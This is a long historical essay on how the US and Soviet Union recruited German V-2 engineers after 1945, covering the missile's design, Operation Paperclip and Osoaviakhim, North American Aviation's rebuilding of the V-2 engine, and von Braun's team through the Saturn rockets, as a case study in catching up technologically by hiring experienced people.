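# Postwar recruitment of German rocket engineers as a model for catching up in technology

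## The V-2 in 1945 and how the victors divided its makers, parts and papers

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, American, Soviet, British and French teams were already looking for the engineers, parts and papers behind the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. They hired or deported the engineers and shipped home what they could carry. Within about fifteen years, two of the four countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, had intercontinental missiles and satellites. The episode is among the best-known cases of talent-driven catch-up, or closing a technological gap mainly by bringing in people who have already done the work.

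It is not certain that the German engineers closed the technological gap. Drawing on Soviet documents and memoirs, Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, ranked German personnel as the least valuable thing the Soviet Union took from Germany, though he thought the Americans probably got more from theirs. The question still matters because governments and companies continue to try to catch up by hiring engineers and, lately, by copying AI systems.

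Shortening a technological lag would matter most in a replicator industry, whose machines can make most or all of the machines it consists of, so that it grows by doubling. A country that gets missiles five years after its rival is five years late, but a country that starts a replicator industry five years late, where capacity doubles every year, faces a rival industry thirty-two times the size of its own. The German case can help show whether hired engineers could shorten such a lag, but only once it is clear what the engineers knew and what the victors had to get from other sources.

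### The missile

The V-2, which its engineers called the A-4, stood 14 metres tall and weighed close to 13 tonnes at launch. Two-thirds of that weight was propellant: 3.6 tonnes of alcohol and 5 tonnes of liquid oxygen, according to RussianSpaceWeb, a website on the history of spaceflight. A ballistic missile runs its engine only at the start of the flight and then coasts, so where it lands depends on its speed and direction when the engine stops. The V-2's engine burned for about 70 seconds and brought the missile to 5,760 kilometres an hour.

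Supplying that engine with propellant was a large part of the problem. Earlier rockets had pushed their propellants out of pressurised tanks, but such tanks become too heavy as the rocket grows, so the V-2 used a turbopump. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, in *V-2 Rocket*, a 580-horsepower turbine turned the pumps at about 3,800 revolutions a minute, and the pumps forced 58 kilograms of alcohol and 72 kilograms of liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber every second. The burning mixture reached around 2,700°C, according to New Space Economy, which is hot enough to melt steel. To cool the chamber, the engineers ran the alcohol through a jacket around it before burning it, and let some seep through small holes to form a cooler film along the inner wall. The engine produced about 25 tons of thrust.

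Steering relied on gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep pointing the same way while the rocket turns around them. When the missile strayed from its programmed path, signals from the gyroscopes moved small rudders in the exhaust jet. These rudders worked even when the missile was too slow for its fins to have any effect. The engine also had to shut off at the right speed, to within one part in a thousand. An integrating accelerometer, which adds up acceleration over time to give speed, can trigger the shutoff. When Walter Dornberger's group set this requirement in 1936, none of them knew what an accelerometer looked like.

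*The German V-2* (Dornberger, 1963), written by the army officer who had run the programme from the start, shows how far his engineers had to go. In March 1936 he set the specification by doubling the range of the First World War's Paris Gun and multiplying its explosive charge by a hundred, while keeping the missile small enough to pass through a European railway tunnel. His engineers calculated that they needed 55,000 pounds of thrust, but their biggest combustion chamber produced only 3,300. They did not close that gap until October 1942, when the third missile they launched broke every record for range, altitude and speed. The army spent 300 million marks on its research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, which employed about 17,000 people at its peak.

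The V-2 became more reliable only late in the war, and never fully so. In the test firings of the first production series, by Dornberger's count, a tenth of the missiles fell back onto the launch site, a fifth exploded on the way up, and two-fifths flew the whole course but blew apart two or three miles above the ground. The causes were small. Vibration opened a relay and loosened pipe fittings, and the skin near the nose was too weak for the heat of re-entry. The engineers understood the problem with the skin only in the last months of the war, and a riveted cuff around the weak section helped. By then the army was already using the missile in combat. It launched 3,745 between September 1944 and March 1945, including those for tests and training, and about three-quarters came down within a target circle of 18 miles. Dornberger had specified an error of 0.3 per cent of the range, and he blamed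 drifting gyroscopes for the failure to meet it.

The V-2 was poor value as a weapon, although Dornberger disagreed. He compared its price of about $38,000 with $1,250,000 for a bomber, which also lost its crew when it went down. Harrison includes development costs and concludes that each missile was expensive, both against the value of what it hit and in terms of the submarines and night fighters that Germany went without. By his figures, the V-2 carried a warhead of about a ton some 240 kilometres (RussianSpaceWeb gives a maximum of 330), and a conventional warhead of that size did as much damage as an ordinary bomb. The countries that had just beaten Germany still wanted the missile because of what it could be developed into.

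### Why nobody else had one

The Soviet Union led the world in small solid-fuelled rockets like the Katyusha, which trucks fired in salvoes over about five kilometres, but it had achieved little with large liquid-fuelled rockets. Its experimental rocket fighter, the BI-1, flew in 1942 on an engine of 1.1 tons' thrust. Harrison estimates that the V-2 was 15 or 20 times as powerful as the largest liquid-fuelled rocket Soviet engineers had built. That implies a maximum Soviet thrust of about a ton and a half, the level Dornberger's group was at in 1936. Harrison judges that Britain was also behind Germany, and the United States well behind Britain. Both were rich countries, so a shortage of money cannot fully explain why other countries lagged behind Germany.

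Politics had done a good deal to hold back Soviet rocketry. In Stalin's purge of 1937, the secret police executed Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the army's chief advocate of rocketry, as a traitor. That year they also arrested the director of the national rocket institute and the Katyusha's designer, Georgy Langemak, who did not survive. In June 1938 the authorities suspended work on a rocket plane by Sergei Korolev, who would later lead the Soviet missile programme. The police arrested him a few days later, and he received ten years' forced labour as a saboteur. Valentin Glushko, the leading expert on liquid-fuelled engines, also went to prison. Both men later worked in a prison design bureau on booster rockets for piston-engined aircraft, until the state released them in the summer of 1944. The purges decimated the aviation industry as a whole, not just rocketry, according to Asif Siddiqi's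 introduction to *Rockets and People*, the memoirs of Chertok, a Soviet engineer who went to Germany in 1945.

Harrison argues that if the Soviet Union had not arrested its rocket designers, its lag in rocket aircraft would have been much shorter, but he thinks it improbable that they would have moved to long-range missiles. Making a solid-fuelled barrage rocket somewhat bigger spoils its shotgun effect, and a small liquid-fuelled rocket costs too much to use on a battlefield target. Only a very large missile could reach a target worth the expense, such as a city, so a designer who improved his rockets gradually would have had disappointing results until then. Germany developed such a missile because one army office was willing to fund the work for more than a decade.

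Harrison also raises the possibility that Soviet caution made sense, since a relatively poor country can let richer ones pay to explore an uncertain technology and then copy what works. He quotes the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who disliked the Soviet habit of fully supporting domestic ideas only after Western experience had proved them.

### Four channels, and what the recipient needs

A latecomer can acquire know-how through four channels: a demonstration that the technology works, hardware, documents, and people. Harrison counts three because he groups documents with hardware. Separating them is useful here because the Americans and the Soviets obtained such different amounts of each.

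A country can learn from another's working rocket with almost no effort. In September 1944 Soviet troops overran a V-2 proving ground near Dębica in south-eastern Poland and sent fuel tanks, combustion chambers and pieces of the guidance system to Moscow. Engineers there immediately began thinking about long-range missiles with the V-2 as their baseline, well before they could have copied it. Knowing that such a rocket is possible may help the officials who fund the research even more. In 1931, Dornberger recalled, a branch chief in the German ordnance office reported that a liquid-fuelled rocket could never lift itself off the ground, and the report almost ended the work. Ten years later the theorist Hermann Oberth, who knew nothing of Peenemünde, asked for $10,000 to develop a rocket with a range of 200 miles. After 1944 officials had no reason to believe the branch chief's claim, and anyone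 who had seen the scale of the German effort would have known that Oberth's budget was too small.

An engineer can learn a machine's dimensions, weights and materials by examining it, but not how to make those materials. Soviet engineers faced this problem as soon as they set out to build an exact copy of the V-2, because the missile contained many different steels and other alloys, as well as many non-metallic parts. Fourmilab, reviewing the second volume of Chertok's memoirs, concludes that copying a foreign machine may be harder than developing one's own.

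Documents record some of what the hardware doesn't show, such as tolerances, test results and the reasons for design choices. But they go out of date. Dornberger's engineers released about 60,000 design changes between the time they thought the missile was ready for mass production and the end of the war. A workshop that built from an early set of drawings would have had to rediscover many of the same faults.

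People bring knowledge that was never written down. Some of it is tacit, meaning that they use it but often cannot put it into words. A drawing could show the riveted cuff, but it was harder to write down how to hunt for a fault that destroys the evidence, with almost no measurements from the flight. The Peenemünde engineers had learned that over years of explosions. Much of this knowledge belonged to the group more than to any one member. Dornberger refused to name an inventor for the V-2 and said that if there had to be one, it was the team. Harrison, looking from the receiving end, comes to a similar view: embodied knowledge was the hardest part of the technology to transfer because it existed mainly in a collective. Some of the Germans who worked for the Soviet Union in 1945 and 1946 were also reluctant to share what they could have explained, because it was all they had to bargain with.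 Better treatment might have persuaded them to share it, but tacit knowledge is harder to obtain, even from someone who is willing.

How well a country can use the engineers, parts and papers it acquires depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning its skills, industry, money and organisation. The economic historian David Landes, quoted by Harrison, wrote that "good innovators make good imitators." The Soviet Union had more of this capacity in rocketry than its lack of a V-2 suggests. By the end of 1945, 30 or more of its best rocket specialists were at work in Germany. They had been launching liquid-fuelled rockets since 1933 and, by one participant's account, arrived with lists of the establishments they wanted to see. The Soviet Union had less capacity in jet engines, because its industry could not yet supply the metals and fuels that a turbojet needs. The first Soviet design got no further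 than ground experiments in 1945.

Dornberger held that any skilled group facing the same problem under the same conditions would have arrived at the same solutions. If he was right, a latecomer with a strong engineering base needs money and proof that the technology works, and everything else mostly saves time. The conditions matter a lot, though, since his own group had an army that kept funding it through years of failure.

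### Who got what

Early in 1945 most of the remaining staff and equipment at Peenemünde moved to Thuringia in central Germany, close to the Mittelwerk, the underground factory near Nordhausen that mass-produced the V-2. American troops reached the area first, although the Allies had assigned it to the Soviet zone of occupation. Before handing it over, the Americans sent parts for about 100 missiles from the Mittelwerk by rail to Antwerp and then across the Atlantic. They also took 14 tons of technical papers that Wernher von Braun, Peenemünde's technical director, and his colleagues had hidden in a tunnel in the Harz mountains.

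Sources disagree on how long the interval lasted. Harrison dates the handover of the factory to 1 June 1945. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II*, Soviet engineers learned only at the end of June that the Red Army would take over Thuringia, and they reached Nordhausen on 14 July (the page gives the year as 1946, clearly an error). The later date looks more likely.

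Above all, the Americans had first choice of the people. The US Army's wish list named 115 rocket specialists, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. According to another article on the site, von Braun chose them to form a balanced team and said he could not manage with fewer. More than 100 of his team were at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 1946, according to *How Operation Paperclip brought Nazi scientists to the U.S.* (Djangi, 2025).

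Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance expert, was the only one of Peenemünde's top people to choose the Soviet side, apparently with little political motive. According to the account reproduced on rvsn.ruzhany.info, the Americans offered him a contract that left his family behind and that only the US Army could end, and the Gröttrups wanted to stay in Germany. The Soviet Union was then offering work there.

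| Channel | United States | Soviet Union | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Von Braun's group, more than 100 rocket specialists, including most of the leaders | Mostly middle- and lower-ranking staff, with Gröttrup the one senior figure | Harrison; Djangi |
| Missiles | About 100, as parts | 10 complete, of which 5 went to the Soviet Union | Harrison |
| Documents | About 14 tons from the Harz | German government papers stranded in Prague; guidance-system documents from Vienna | Harrison |
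| Plants | None kept | The works in Thuringia, after the Americans had removed much of the contents, and what was left of Peenemünde | Harrison; RussianSpaceWeb |

Because the Soviets had so few documents, they relied on people instead. Gröttrup took charge of hundreds of Germans in Thuringia whose main job, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, was to produce a full set of V-2 drawings and restart production. This fits the contrast Mick draws in *Serving Two Dictators* across all fields of German technology. The Western Allies took a few hundred specialists and preferred to work from captured documents, while the Soviet programme relied much more on the specialists' cooperation.

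### Counting the recruits

Operation Paperclip, the American recruitment programme, began in July 1945 under the name Overcast. Its totals cover many fields besides rocketry, from optics to space medicine. Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, gives 642 arrivals under Paperclip and related schemes up to December 1952, and cites the historian Michael Neufeld's estimate of about 900 from Germany and Austria. Djangi gives 1,500 from those two countries by 1962. The totals differ partly because they use different end dates and include different successor schemes. The US National Archives hold files on about 1,700 people, but some of them came by other routes and some never left Europe.

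The Soviet counterpart was Operation Osoaviakhim, the deportation of German specialists and their families on the night of 21 to 22 October 1946. Mick counts some 2,300 specialists deported that night, out of about 3,000 taken between 1945 and 1947. A breakdown by receiving ministry, originally from the historian Matthias Uhl, adds up to 2,552. Harrison gives 3,000 to 3,500 for the October deportation alone. His lowest figure equals Mick's total for all three years, so he may be including people taken at other times, and the lower figures look safer.

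Rocket specialists were a small part of the German workforce deported to the Soviet Union. Harrison finds 150 Germans attached to the main Soviet rocket institute, and he cites von Braun's later estimate that the deportees included no more than 200 rocket men. War on the Rocks gives "several hundred" at rocket facilities and dates their deportation to 1947, a year later than the other accounts do. Even by the lowest of these figures, the Soviet Union had at least as many German rocket specialists as von Braun had with him in Texas. The American advantage was that von Braun's group was more senior and had worked together for years.

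### Exploitation and denial

The victors recruited some specialists to use their skills and others only to keep them out of the way, and a head count also does not distinguish between the two groups. Hagmann explains these aims in the terms of the time, exploitation and denial. Exploitation meant using specialists to catch up in fields where the United States thought it was behind. Denial meant keeping them from a rival, which came to mean the Soviet Union, and it became the dominant aim as relations with Moscow worsened.

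The Western Allies also tried to keep scientists outside rocketry from working for the Soviet Union. In 1949 American officials listed Austrian scientists, including Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs" because Vienna lay inside the Soviet zone. The US Army had earlier moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena, a centre of the optical industry in what became the Soviet zone of Germany, to Heidenheim in the west. Only a few of the scientists were ever offered work in America. Britain interned Germany's leading nuclear physicists in an English country house for the same reason.

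The programmes are hard to judge as a way of catching up because they also aimed to keep engineers from working for rival countries. Paying an engineer to sit idle in Texas wasted money if the aim was to use his knowledge, but it still kept him from a rival, and the same budget covered both aims. So the size of Paperclip is weak evidence of how much the United States expected to learn from its recruits, and weaker evidence of how much it did learn.

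### The Mittelwerk and the screening of recruits

Concentration camp prisoners had built the missiles that the Americans shipped out of the Mittelwerk. British bombers attacked Peenemünde on the night of 17 to 18 August 1943, and production moved underground. The prisoners came from Dora, a subcamp of Buchenwald. Thousands died of exhaustion or were killed by SS guards. The leading rocket engineers visited the tunnels regularly and saw the conditions, Mick writes, and recent research has established that Dornberger and Arthur Rudolph, a senior member of the rocket team, had specifically asked for prisoners.

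Dornberger mentions none of this in his own history, where he describes Nordhausen only as the site of underground mass-production facilities. His price of $38,000 should be read with that in mind. When Chertok later asked Irmgard Gröttrup, Helmut's wife, how the engineers had lived with what went on in the factory, she denied that most of them had known much about it.

None of the Allies let a Nazi past stand in the way of recruitment. Soviet reports classed many of the deported Germans as fascists, and some celebrated Hitler's birthday in a Soviet factory in 1948. The ministries that employed them kept them at work because they cared about research results.

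The American procedure was more formal. Investigators checked a candidate's criminal record and political past and asked referees about his views. They also checked whether he had belonged to Nazi organisations, but membership did not disqualify him. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer who ended his career directing an army research laboratory, left for the United States before a German denazification court had ruled on his case, so the court dropped it.

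The programme's name has two explanations. Hagmann traces it to the clips that held the candidates' files together. The historian Brian Crim told Djangi that recruiters put a paperclip on the file of anyone they wanted, to signal that investigators should give his record only a cursory look. Crim called the vetting deliberately shoddy and said most of the scientists had belonged to the Nazi Party or other prohibited organisations. Von Braun had been an SS officer. By the 1950s the screeners had shifted their attention to communist sympathies.

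Two of the recruits had held senior posts at the Mittelwerk. Georg Rickhey, who had managed the supply of enslaved workers, came to the United States but went back to Germany in 1947 to face war crimes charges, and the court acquitted him. Rudolph, who had managed rocket production under Rickhey, stayed in the United States and helped develop the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon in 1969. In the early 1980s the US Justice Department prepared a war crimes case against him, and in 1984 he gave up his American citizenship and left the country to avoid a trial.

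## The United States, 1945 to 1969: a team kept together and slowly given work

Wernher von Braun and six colleagues landed in Boston on 29 September 1945. More than 100 others followed. The US Army settled the group at Fort Bliss, Texas, and put it to work at the White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico. On 16 July 1969, a Saturn V rocket designed by von Braun's team took off with the first men to land on the Moon.

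From 1945 to 1950, the Army had little for the German team to do. During that time a company in Los Angeles took the V-2's engine apart and built a better one, with only occasional help from the Germans. How much American rocketry owed to the Germans depends a good deal on how one weighs the team's work against the company's.

### Waiting at Fort Bliss

The Germans' main job was to reassemble V-2s from parts the Army had shipped out of the Mittelwerk, and to help fire them at White Sands. The Army wanted its own people to get used to large rockets, and scientists wanted to send instruments into the upper atmosphere. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), a history of the Moon rocket, describes the Hermes programme, in which General Electric worked with the team to gradually improve the V-2 and gained experience with rockets along the way. In another project, Bumper, the engineers put small American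 rockets on top of V-2s, and one of the small rockets reached an altitude of 393 kilometres.

None of this required the team to develop a new large rocket. Engineers did propose one under Hermes, according to *MSFC Propulsion Center of Excellence is Built on Solid Foundation* (Wright, 1995). It would have had three stages, a range of 2,000 miles and a first-stage thrust of 600,000 pounds, about ten times the V-2's. More modest studies replaced the plan because it was too ambitious. Heppenheimer's *Postwar U.S. Rocketry* describes the Germans in these years as waiting for a project that could use their talents, while the Navy and the Air Force started rockets of their own.

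Money was short, and the armed services competed over who should build missiles. The Air Force, which had the strongest claim to long-range weapons, preferred jet-powered winged cruise missiles because no American rocket could yet carry the heavy atomic bombs of the time. When budget cuts in 1947 forced it to choose between its bombers and some of its more advanced weapons, it protected the bombers. From then until early 1951, the United States had no project for an intercontinental ballistic missile.

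The Army had a reason to keep paying the Germans even when it had little work for them, since this kept them out of Soviet hands. It also kept the team together. If much of the know-how behind the V-2 belonged to the team as a whole, as Dornberger and Harrison both thought, five slack years probably did less damage than breaking up the team would have.

### The Korean War and the Redstone

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and in June 1950 war broke out in Korea. The Army had meanwhile set up a rocket centre at Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, and von Braun's team moved there in April 1950. That autumn the Army gave the team one of the Hermes studies, C-1, with very high priority for turning it into a missile with a range of 500 miles. The team had been in America for five years before it got the kind of work it had done at Peenemünde. It got this work because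 military budgets were rising fast and the Army wanted a missile that could carry an atomic bomb, not because its members had become more skilled since 1945.

The Redstone, as the Army called the missile, ended up with a range of about 200 miles, hardly more than the V-2's. It first flew on 20 August 1953 and came down after only 8,000 yards. The team fired 36 more before the Army declared it operational in 1958. NASA attributes the slow pace to a cautious, step-by-step method that the Germans had developed at Peenemünde and later applied to the Saturn rockets. The team had already taken the V-2 from the drawing board to mass production. That experience may have made its rockets more reliable, but the team still needed more than seven years to get the Redstone into service.

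The team also saved itself one of the hardest jobs, because it did not develop the Redstone's engine. It took one that already existed.

### How North American Aviation rebuilt the V-2 engine

The engine came from North American Aviation, which had built more than 42,000 aircraft during the war and had no rocket business when the war ended. Within about two months, contract cancellations had cut its workforce from 100,000 to 6,500. Its head, James Kindelberger, decided that part of the company's future lay in missiles. Late in 1945 he hired William Bollay, who had run turbojet development for the Navy, to set up a research laboratory.

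Bollay's engineers first tested engines in the company car park, sheltering behind the blade of a bulldozer. They ran a surplus engine of 1,000 pounds' thrust and then built their own, some of which produced as little as 50 pounds. In 1946 the Army Air Forces gave the company a contract for a missile with a range of up to 500 miles. Bollay proposed putting wings on the V-2, as the Germans had planned to do. The missile later became known as the Navaho.

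The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes the company's three-phase plan for the engine. The engineers would first overhaul and test a complete V-2 propulsion system, then redesign it to American standards and build it with American methods. The third phase, which the company added in the spring of 1947, was to develop a new engine by improving on the V-2's design.

Two V-2 engines arrived in 1946. According to *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2020), the engineers disassembled them, examined every part, then reassembled and tested them. They then redrew the engine with American fasteners, gaskets and materials. Because the Los Angeles team wasn't trying to make an exact copy, it avoided the trouble Soviet engineers had in reproducing the V-2's German alloys. The company built three of these Americanised engines and passed propellants through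 them to measure the flow, but never fired them. McCutcheon says this phase ended early in 1947. The National Space Society, relying on one of the company's own reports, says the first of the three engines was finished only in early 1949, which seems the safer date.

The engineers learned what was wrong with the original by building a copy. Edward Hall, the Air Force officer who was paying for the work, recalled that "it wasn't really a very good engine." He complained most about the injector, the part that sprays fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber. Early in the German programme, Peenemünde's engineers had made a cup-shaped injector that worked well in an engine of 3,300 pounds' thrust. Their colleague Walter Thiel grouped 18 of these cups at the top of one large chamber to get the V-2's 56,000 pounds. This gave the Germans a working engine sooner, but it complicated the plumbing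 because each cup needed its own oxygen pipe.

Thiel had also worked on a simpler injector, a flat plate full of holes, like a shower head. It never went into production. The National Space Society writes that his associates tested it successfully before the end of the war, but McCutcheon writes that they could not get it to work because the combustion became unstable. North American obtained a German engine with this injector and started the third phase from it.

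By then the engine also needed more thrust, because in February 1948 the Air Force had told the company to extend the missile's range to 1,000 miles. That meant adding ramjets, engines that use their forward speed to compress incoming air, and the extra weight raised the required thrust to 75,000 pounds. The engineers got the added thrust mostly by raising the pressure in the combustion chamber, and kept the narrowest part of the nozzle as wide as on the German engine.

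| Part | V-2 engine | North American's engine |
|---|---|---|
| Propellants | Alcohol and water (75 to 25), with liquid oxygen | The same |
| Cooling | Alcohol between double walls, and a film of alcohol on the inner wall | The same, with the holes for the film moved to the rim of the injector |
| Chamber | Roughly spherical | Cylindrical, which was easier to make |
| Injector | 18 cups, each with an oxygen pipe | One flat plate with one oxygen pipe |
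| Turbopump | A turbine between two pumps, driven by steam from hydrogen peroxide | The same layout on a single shaft, about 1,000 revolutions a minute faster |
| Thrust | 56,000 pounds | 75,000 pounds |
| Weight | 2,484 pounds | 1,475 pounds |

The new engine was harder to run than to design. The company leased land in the Santa Susana Mountains for a test centre, and the facilities it built in these years cost more than $1 million of its own money and $1.5 million from the Air Force. It invited important guests to a firing on 2 March 1950, but the combustion chamber exploded when the countdown reached zero. A designer had made the liquid oxygen dome out of mild steel, not realising that the steel would turn brittle at minus 183 degrees Celsius. Other chambers suffered "hard starts", pressure surges at ignition that could instantly wreck an injector.

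In November 1950 the complete engine reached full thrust, but combustion was still unstable whenever the engine built up to full power. The V-2's 18 cups had prevented this by acting as small preliminary burners. With a single plate, the flame could surge through the whole chamber. The engineers tried one pattern of holes after another. At first each jet of oxygen met two jets of fuel. In the pattern that finally worked, fuel jets hit other fuel jets and oxygen jets hit other oxygen jets. The engineers had the problem under control by March 1951, and McCutcheon calls it the first problem the Americans solved that the Germans had failed to solve.

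### Where the engine needed Germans

The Germans' share of this work is easier to distinguish than usual because most of them were in Texas and Alabama, while the engine was being developed in California. Von Braun and Konrad Dannenberg, who had worked on the version with the flat injector, met North American's engineers to pass on what they knew. Several other Peenemünde veterans also consulted for the company. One of them, Dieter Huzel, joined it full time and designed and built test facilities.

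The recorded contributions of these men mostly concern testing. They suggested a device that shut the engine down automatically when combustion became rough, and it saved many chambers. Walther Riedel, another of the veterans, played an important part in bringing the hard starts under control. Drawings and dismantled engines contain little of this knowledge of how large engines malfunction, but a handful of visitors and one employee were enough to supply it.

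The company could take the V-2 engine apart, redraw it and make it lighter with just the hardware and its own engineers, but it had nobody but the Germans to ask about the instability. They may well have saved it a year or two of wrecked chambers, though that is a guess. Even with their advice, the company took more than four years to get from the first V-2 engine to a reliable one of its own.

German ideas also sent the company in the wrong direction. Bollay had taken the idea of a winged V-2 from Peenemünde, where engineers had tried it twice in the last winter of the war. The first crashed within seconds, and the second lost a wing. When North American tested the design in its own supersonic wind tunnel, the engineers found that it was badly unstable at high speed and had to start again with a different shape. The Navaho cost $690 million to research and develop, but the Air Force cancelled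 it in 1957, before it entered service, because ballistic missiles had overtaken it.

### What became of the engine

The Navaho's designers soon wanted more than the engine's 75,000 pounds of thrust and nearly dropped it. But von Braun needed about that much thrust for the Redstone, and in March 1951 the Army gave North American a contract for the engine. It was the first American rocket engine with more thrust than the V-2's, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Rocket Engine Evolution*. It descended from the German team's own V-2 engine, but produced a third more thrust and weighed two-fifths less. Between the first version and the seventh, the company cut the number of parts in the system of gas valves and regulators from 31 to 10, by McCutcheon's count.

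The next engine owed much less to Germany. To reach 120,000 pounds of thrust, the designers needed a better way to cool the chamber, so they built the chamber from thin steel tubes that carried the fuel. An engineer at Reaction Motors, one of only two American firms making liquid-fuelled engines when the war ended, had applied for a patent on the method in 1950. A small burner drove the turbine with some of the rocket's own propellants instead of hydrogen peroxide, and gears let the turbine spin faster than the pumps. McCutcheon writes that engines derived from the German design had by then reached their peak.

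North American raised the thrust to 150,000 pounds, and the engine powered the Atlas, Thor and Jupiter missiles. A modified version, the H-1, powered the first stage of the Saturn I. The Saturn V's F-1 engines, at 1.5 million pounds each, also had roots in the Navaho work. Historians of the programme often point out that all of these engines descend from the V-2's, but the F-1 inherited only the general scheme, in which a turbopump feeds a chamber cooled by the fuel.

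### American rockets without the team

The United States had rocket engineers before any Germans arrived. A group at the California Institute of Technology began rocket research in 1936 and received the first federal money for rockets in 1939. It worked on small rockets to help heavily loaded aircraft take off and later, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, developed the Corporal, a liquid-fuelled missile with a range of 60 to 75 miles. The same work produced the small rocket on top of the Bumper V-2s. The Navy had the Viking, a research rocket that first flew in 1949 and used a Reaction Motors engine with 20,000 pounds of thrust.

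The most important of these efforts for the intercontinental missile was at Convair, an aircraft company in San Diego. In 1946 its engineer Karel Bossart won a study contract for a long-range missile and found $1.9 million to build a test rocket, the MX-774. He copied the V-2's outline so that his designers could use German aerodynamic data. The rocket was otherwise different. It was smaller and much lighter than the V-2 and used an existing American engine of 8,000 pounds' thrust. Bossart steered it by swivelling the engine instead of putting rudders in the exhaust. Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, had patented that idea, and the Germans had tried it on some V-2s.

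The Air Force cancelled the project in 1947, when the first test rocket of its new design was nearly complete. Convair spent the remaining money on three launches in 1948. Each time the engine cut out early, when the rocket had reached about 30 of the 100 miles Bossart was aiming for. His engineers found the fault after the third flight but had no money for a fourth. Meanwhile, the Army had von Braun's experienced team firing old V-2s in the desert, with no new design to build. Both services had engineers they were not fully using, so it is hard to argue that a lack of talent was holding America back in 1948.

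Convair got a new contract in January 1951 for the missile that became the Atlas. Bossart saved weight by leaving out most of the frame. He made the tanks of very thin stainless steel and kept them stiff with pressurised helium, much as air keeps a tyre in shape. The empty airframe weighed less than 2 per cent as much as the propellants it held.

The Atlas missile made slow progress until the hydrogen bomb eased the requirements for size and accuracy. An atomic bomb was so heavy that it needed an enormous rocket, and its blast was small enough that the rocket needed very accurate guidance. In 1953 and 1954 government studies, including one by a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann, concluded that hydrogen bombs would soon be much lighter and far more powerful. According to Heppenheimer, a warhead could then miss by up to three miles and still destroy its target. The designers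 cut the Atlas from five engines to three. The Air Force gave it top priority in May 1954 and had it flying successfully by 1958. The missile contained some German knowledge, since its engines came from North American Aviation, but von Braun's team did not design it.

### Explorer 1 and the test against Vanguard

The launch of the first American satellite allows a direct comparison between the German team and an American one. In 1955 the United States decided to orbit a satellite, and von Braun's group offered a rocket based on the Redstone. The selection committee chose the Navy's Vanguard, which was based on the Viking, arguing in part that the Viking had been a research rocket from the start and that work on it would not disturb the missile programme.

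Von Braun's team continued its rocket work by testing how warheads survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere. The rocket it built for these tests, the Jupiter C, was very nearly a satellite launcher. It was a Redstone with longer tanks, a stronger fuel, and upper stages that used solid-fuel motors from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In August 1957 a Jupiter C with a dummy fourth stage lifted a model nose cone 600 miles high. Von Braun said afterwards that with a live fourth stage and a different trajectory, the United States would have had its satellite.

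The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October. The first complete Vanguard blew up on the launch pad, and the next one broke apart before it had climbed six kilometres. On 8 November the Secretary of Defense allowed the Army to attempt a satellite launch, and 84 days later, on 31 January 1958, a Jupiter C put Explorer 1 into orbit. The laboratory in California had built both the satellite and the rocket's upper stages.

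Vanguard 1 reached orbit on 17 March, so the German-led team beat the Navy's by 45 days. The German-led team could probably have launched in the summer of 1957 if the government had let it, but even then it would have been only about seven months ahead of the Navy's programme, which started from a much smaller rocket. A summer launch would have beaten Sputnik. That mattered enormously for American prestige, but it would have mattered much less to a country that only wants to have satellites.

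### The Saturn rockets

In 1956 the Army made von Braun's group the core of its new Ballistic Missile Agency. In 1960 hundreds of the agency's engineers moved to NASA, the civilian space agency, and became the nucleus of its Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville. By then the original Germans were a minority among the people they led. In the National WWII Museum's interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), von Braun's biographer Michael Neufeld says that about 20 per cent of at least 1,000 Paperclip recruits belonged to von Braun's American group, or roughly 200 people.

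The Saturn I shows how the team worked. In 1957 its designers wanted a first stage with 1.5 million pounds of thrust, but no single engine that powerful was available, so they combined eight H-1 engines. They made the tank by clustering eight tubes of the Redstone's diameter around one of the Jupiter's. Thiel had done something similar with his 18 cups. All ten Saturn I launches between 1961 and 1965 succeeded, a far better record than that of the V-2's first production series.

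Much of the technology that made the Saturn V possible came from outside the Huntsville team. According to NASA, the Air Force had paid Rocketdyne, North American's rocket division, to study a very large engine as early as 1955, before anyone had designed a vehicle for it. Like the engine of 1950, the F-1 had unstable combustion, and Rocketdyne and Marshall engineers set off small bombs inside it to see whether the flame would become steady again. The upper stages burned liquid hydrogen, which gives about 40 per cent more thrust than kerosene for each pound of propellant burned per second. The aero-engine company Pratt & Whitney had learned to handle liquid hydrogen during secret work for the Air Force. The Huntsville team chose among these technologies, made them fit together and insisted on testing them.

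### How much of it was German

Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex* argues that "German brains" were worth more to America than the freighters full of equipment. The best argument for this view is management. America had plenty of good engineers and factories in 1945, but no group that had taken a large rocket from specification to mass production, with the guidance, engine, airframe and launch crews all ready at the same time. NASA credits Peenemünde with management skills in rocketry that nobody else had. Those skills explain much about the Redstone and the Saturn I, and why the Army could launch a satellite within three months of getting permission.

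The recruitment of von Braun's team explains the long-range missiles much less well. The Air Force ran the Atlas through Ramo-Wooldridge, a firm that two American missile experts had founded in 1953, and gave it the job of making the parts from different contractors work together. The Air Force developed the missile, the factories and the launch sites all at once, nearly the opposite of von Braun's step-by-step method. So America could produce its own systems engineers once it was willing to pay for them. In the mid-1950s the Army's Jupiter, from von Braun's team, competed fairly directly with the Air Force's Thor, from the Douglas Aircraft Company. Both were intermediate-range missiles with much the same engine. The Jupiter made the first successful flight of its class in May 1957, and the Thor first flew successfully later that year.

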